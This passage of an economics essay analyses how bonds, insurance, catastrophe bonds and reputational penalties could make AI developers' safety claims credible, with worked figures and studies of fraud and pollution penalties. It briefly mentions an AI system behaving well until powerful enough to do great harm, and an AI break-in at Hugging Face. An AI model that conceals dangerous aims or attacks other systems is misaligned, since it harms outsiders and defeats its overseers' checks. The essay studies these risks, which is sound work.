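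A company cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion could release a system now or test it for six more months. A catastrophe would do $5 trillion of damage, and the extra testing would cut the chance of one from 2% to 1%. The testing is worth 1% of $5 trillion, or $50 billion, to society. But the developer can lose at most $500 billion, so the testing is worth only 1% of that, or $5 billion, to the developer. If releasing early would earn it an extra $8 billion, it releases early.

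Making this developer post a bond would not change its decision, because the bond would not increase L, the loss that is supposed to deter it. The developer already stands to lose all $500 billion in a catastrophe, and it would still lose $500 billion if it had deposited $100 billion of its own money. The deposit would, however, help victims by keeping that money away from the company's lenders and suppliers.

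A surety with its own money at risk could do more, because it would charge more for the early release. But to make the developer bear the full $50 billion, sureties would have to cover the whole $5 trillion. Anthropic doubts that insurers could cover even far smaller losses. Its share filing warned that its insurance might not be enough for a catastrophic AI incident and that there might be no single insurer with the capacity to cover one (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*).

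The worst disasters would also leave nobody to collect payment. Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). A promise to pay after human extinction costs nothing to make, and the same is true, to a lesser degree, of a promise to pay after a disaster that destroyed the courts or the banks.

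A bond works better if smaller, more frequent incidents trigger it. Suppose an unfit system has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year but a 30% chance of causing a lesser incident, such as breaking into another company's computers. A fit system has a 2% chance of causing such an incident.

| What triggers a $50 billion bond | Expected loss with an unfit system | Expected loss with a fit system |
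|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe | At most $0.5 billion | Close to zero |
| A lesser incident | $15 billion | $1 billion |

If a false attestation is worth $10 billion, only the second bond deters it. The developer could deposit less than $50 billion, since anything above about $33 billion would be enough.

This arrangement assumes that small incidents and catastrophes have similar causes. A system that behaved well until it had enough power to do great harm would never trigger the bond. The bond would also give everyone at the company a reason to hide incidents. Outsiders expose some incidents, as happened with the break-in at Hugging Face. For the rest, the bond would depend on whistleblowers and embedded evaluators, and a company with $33 billion at risk might treat both worse.

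The penalty for concealing an incident should be much larger than the penalty for reporting one, because concealment may go undetected. Suppose a developer forfeits $5 billion for an incident it reports, and has a 25% chance of being caught if it stays silent. It has a financial reason to report only if it would forfeit more than $20 billion when caught concealing the incident.

### Insurance and catastrophe bonds in 2026

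Insurance could make developers safer if insurers charged careless ones more. Insurers have a reason not to be too lenient, because they eventually have to pay the resulting claims. But in 2026 insurers have mostly been withdrawing from AI risks. In August they seemed to be preparing to exclude these risks from their policies (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). By November, exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and most clients had not checked whether they were still covered (Lucas, 2026, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*).

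Other policies do not mention AI, which could lead to disputes over claims, according to a report described in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to give insurers evidence for pricing AI risk, said that most businesses had not bought AI-specific policies (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*). Her company would benefit from a larger market for these policies, but insurers' own exclusions support the claim that cover is shrinking.

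Harbor, a San Francisco start-up that raised $10 million in October, is one of the new companies trying to fill the gap. It wants to monitor every AI agent that a business runs, block bad decisions before they take effect, and put its own money behind the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading. Harbor just raised $10 million* (2026). Harbor would therefore lose money if its monitoring were poor. But its service is for businesses that use AI agents, and $10 million is far too little to back a leading developer's claim about catastrophic risk.

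Developers have some insurance, but Anthropic's did not cover all of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers. Even a loss that the company could easily survive therefore exceeded what its insurers would pay. Anthropic also warned that a catastrophe could exceed insurers' expertise as well as their capacity (EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026)). The lack of expertise may be the harder problem, because an insurer that cannot tell a fit system from an unfit one has to charge both developers the same premium. Nobody can then infer from a developer's insurance whether its system is fit.

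In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, proposes four government policies to strengthen the market and make insurance "an accelerator, not a brake" on the use of AI. More cover would help victims. But for insurance to make attestations more believable, insurers must sometimes slow adoption by refusing to cover unfit systems, because that refusal is the useful signal. Any public support that reduced premiums for careful and careless developers alike would weaken it.

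Catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes, could bring in money from other investors. Investors deposit a sum and earn a high rate of interest, but lose the deposit if a specified disaster happens before the bond matures. A developer could be required to sponsor one before giving a system authority. Outsiders could then use the interest rate to estimate the highest risk of disaster that investors consider plausible. If investors accept 3 percentage points a year more than a safe investment pays, and would lose everything in a disaster, they presumably think its annual chance is no higher than about 3%.

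Investors in an AI catastrophe bond would know less about the system than its developer does, so their estimate of the risk might be little more than a guess unless embedded evaluators could share their findings. They would also ignore the risk of extinction, since they could not spend the money if it happened. Catastrophe bonds and forfeitable deposits for AI still appear to be only ideas, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is known to have put up a deposit behind a safety claim.

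### Reputation as a bond

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when the risk of losing its good name is enough to keep a company honest. A company that cheats its customers gains at once but loses the profits it would have earned from their future purchases. It keeps its promises if those lost profits, discounted to today's value, exceed the gain from cheating. Customers therefore have to pay more than the product costs to make, since otherwise the company would have no future profits to lose.

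Klein and Leffler use this theory to explain why a company's advertising can be a sign of reliability even if the advertisements contain no information: the company will recover what it spent on them only if customers keep coming back. The theory also implies that fierce price competition makes companies less trustworthy. If rivals force an AI developer to sell at cost, it has no premium to protect.

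The value of a reputation also depends on how long the company expects to benefit from it. Suppose trust earns a developer an extra $1 billion a year, and the developer discounts future money at 10% a year.

| How long the developer expects trust to pay | Value of that trust today |
|---|---|
| 1 year | $0.9 billion |
| 2 years | $1.7 billion |
| 5 years | $3.8 billion |
| 10 years | $6.1 billion |
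| For ever | $10 billion |

A developer that expects to stay in business forever has $10 billion to lose, but one that thinks the race will be decided in two years, after which its reputation will no longer matter, has only about $1.7 billion. If a lie has a 20% chance of being exposed, the expected loss is $2 billion in the first case and about $0.35 billion in the second, so a lie worth $1 billion is profitable only in the second. If exposure takes a year, only the second year's profit is still at stake, and the expected loss falls further, to about $0.17 billion.

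A developer that believes the race will be short could therefore become less honest, even if that belief is wrong. If it instead expects the winners to keep selling for decades to governments and companies that could still switch to a competitor, trust would be worth more than it is now.

### Market penalties for fraud and pollution

*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) estimated how much companies lose when outsiders discover misconduct. It examined all 585 companies against which the US government brought enforcement actions for financial misrepresentation between 1978 and 2002. Fines and other legal penalties averaged only $23.5 million per company, but their shares lost an average of 38% of their value as the news came out.

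Part of that fall merely corrected prices that false accounts had inflated, and part reflected the legal penalties that investors expected. Karpoff and colleagues subtracted both and attributed the rest to lost reputation, meaning that customers, suppliers and lenders would offer the company worse terms. For a share worth $100 before the news, the average loss divides roughly as follows:

| Reason for the fall | Loss |
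|---|---|
| Correcting the false accounts | $9 |
| Expected legal penalties | $3 |
| Lost reputation | $25 |

The reputational loss was more than seven and a half times the legal penalty. It tended to be larger at companies that relied more on implicit contracts, the unwritten understandings with customers, suppliers and staff that depend on trust. This is what Klein and Leffler's theory would predict. But the estimate is what remains after subtraction, so it also includes the effect of any other bad news that came out with the fraud, such as evidence that the managers were incompetent.

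These losses were large enough to deter many frauds, at least from the shareholders' point of view. For every dollar by which a company had inflated its value, exposure cost it that dollar and another $3.08. Inflating the value by a dollar therefore loses money on average if the chance of exposure is above 1/4.08, or about 25%. Karpoff and colleagues very roughly estimate that chance at 40%, by comparing the number of enforcement actions with the number of companies that corrected their accounts. The true chance may be much lower, because some frauds lead to neither enforcement nor a correction. Managers who sell their shares before a fraud is exposed can also profit from it even when the other shareholders lose on average.

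The result for pollution was very different. Jonathan Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly studied 478 environmental violations between 1980 and 2000. Share prices fell by an average of 1.69% when the press first reported an allegation and by 1.58% when the authorities announced formal charges, according to *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, a summary by the research centre of the investment company Mirova. The mean fine or damage award was $13.2 million in cases where the researchers had figures. They found that the companies' losses were about as large as their legal costs, so there was little sign of a separate loss from damaged reputation.

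The most likely reason for the difference is that the two offences harm different people. Accounting fraud harms investors and lenders, who then demand better terms or refuse to deal with the company. Pollution mostly harms the neighbours. A customer who buys steel or paper from a polluter gets the same product as before and may not know about the violation.

### Which pattern fits AI

Harm from AI could follow either pattern. If a developer falsely attests that its system can run a power grid, the failure will hurt the grid's operator, who is a customer. Other operators will wonder whether to believe the developer's other claims. This case resembles accounting fraud, so the developer could lose far more in sales than in fines.

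The catastrophic risks that most concern safety researchers look more like pollution, because the harm falls mainly on outsiders. If a criminal used a model to make a biological weapon, most of the victims would never have paid for the model, and its customers could still use it to write software as well as before. The break-in at Hugging Face also harmed an outside company rather than OpenAI's paying customers. Customers might even prefer a model that pursues their goals aggressively, as long as other people bear the damage.

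Unlike polluters, AI developers depend heavily on a few hundred researchers who could easily find work elsewhere. Many of these researchers care about harm to outsiders, and Amodei's account of how recruits influence rival companies suggests that a bad reputation for safety can make hiring more expensive. However, most of OpenAI's staff used their leverage in 2023 to bring back the chief executive, so employees cannot be relied on to punish a developer whose shares they own.

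If the pattern seen with pollution holds for AI developers, the market will add little to the legal penalty. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is too small to matter to investors in a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. If courts made developers pay for the harm they do to outsiders, investors would have a reason to check whether a developer's safety claims were true, but only for harms the company could afford to pay for.
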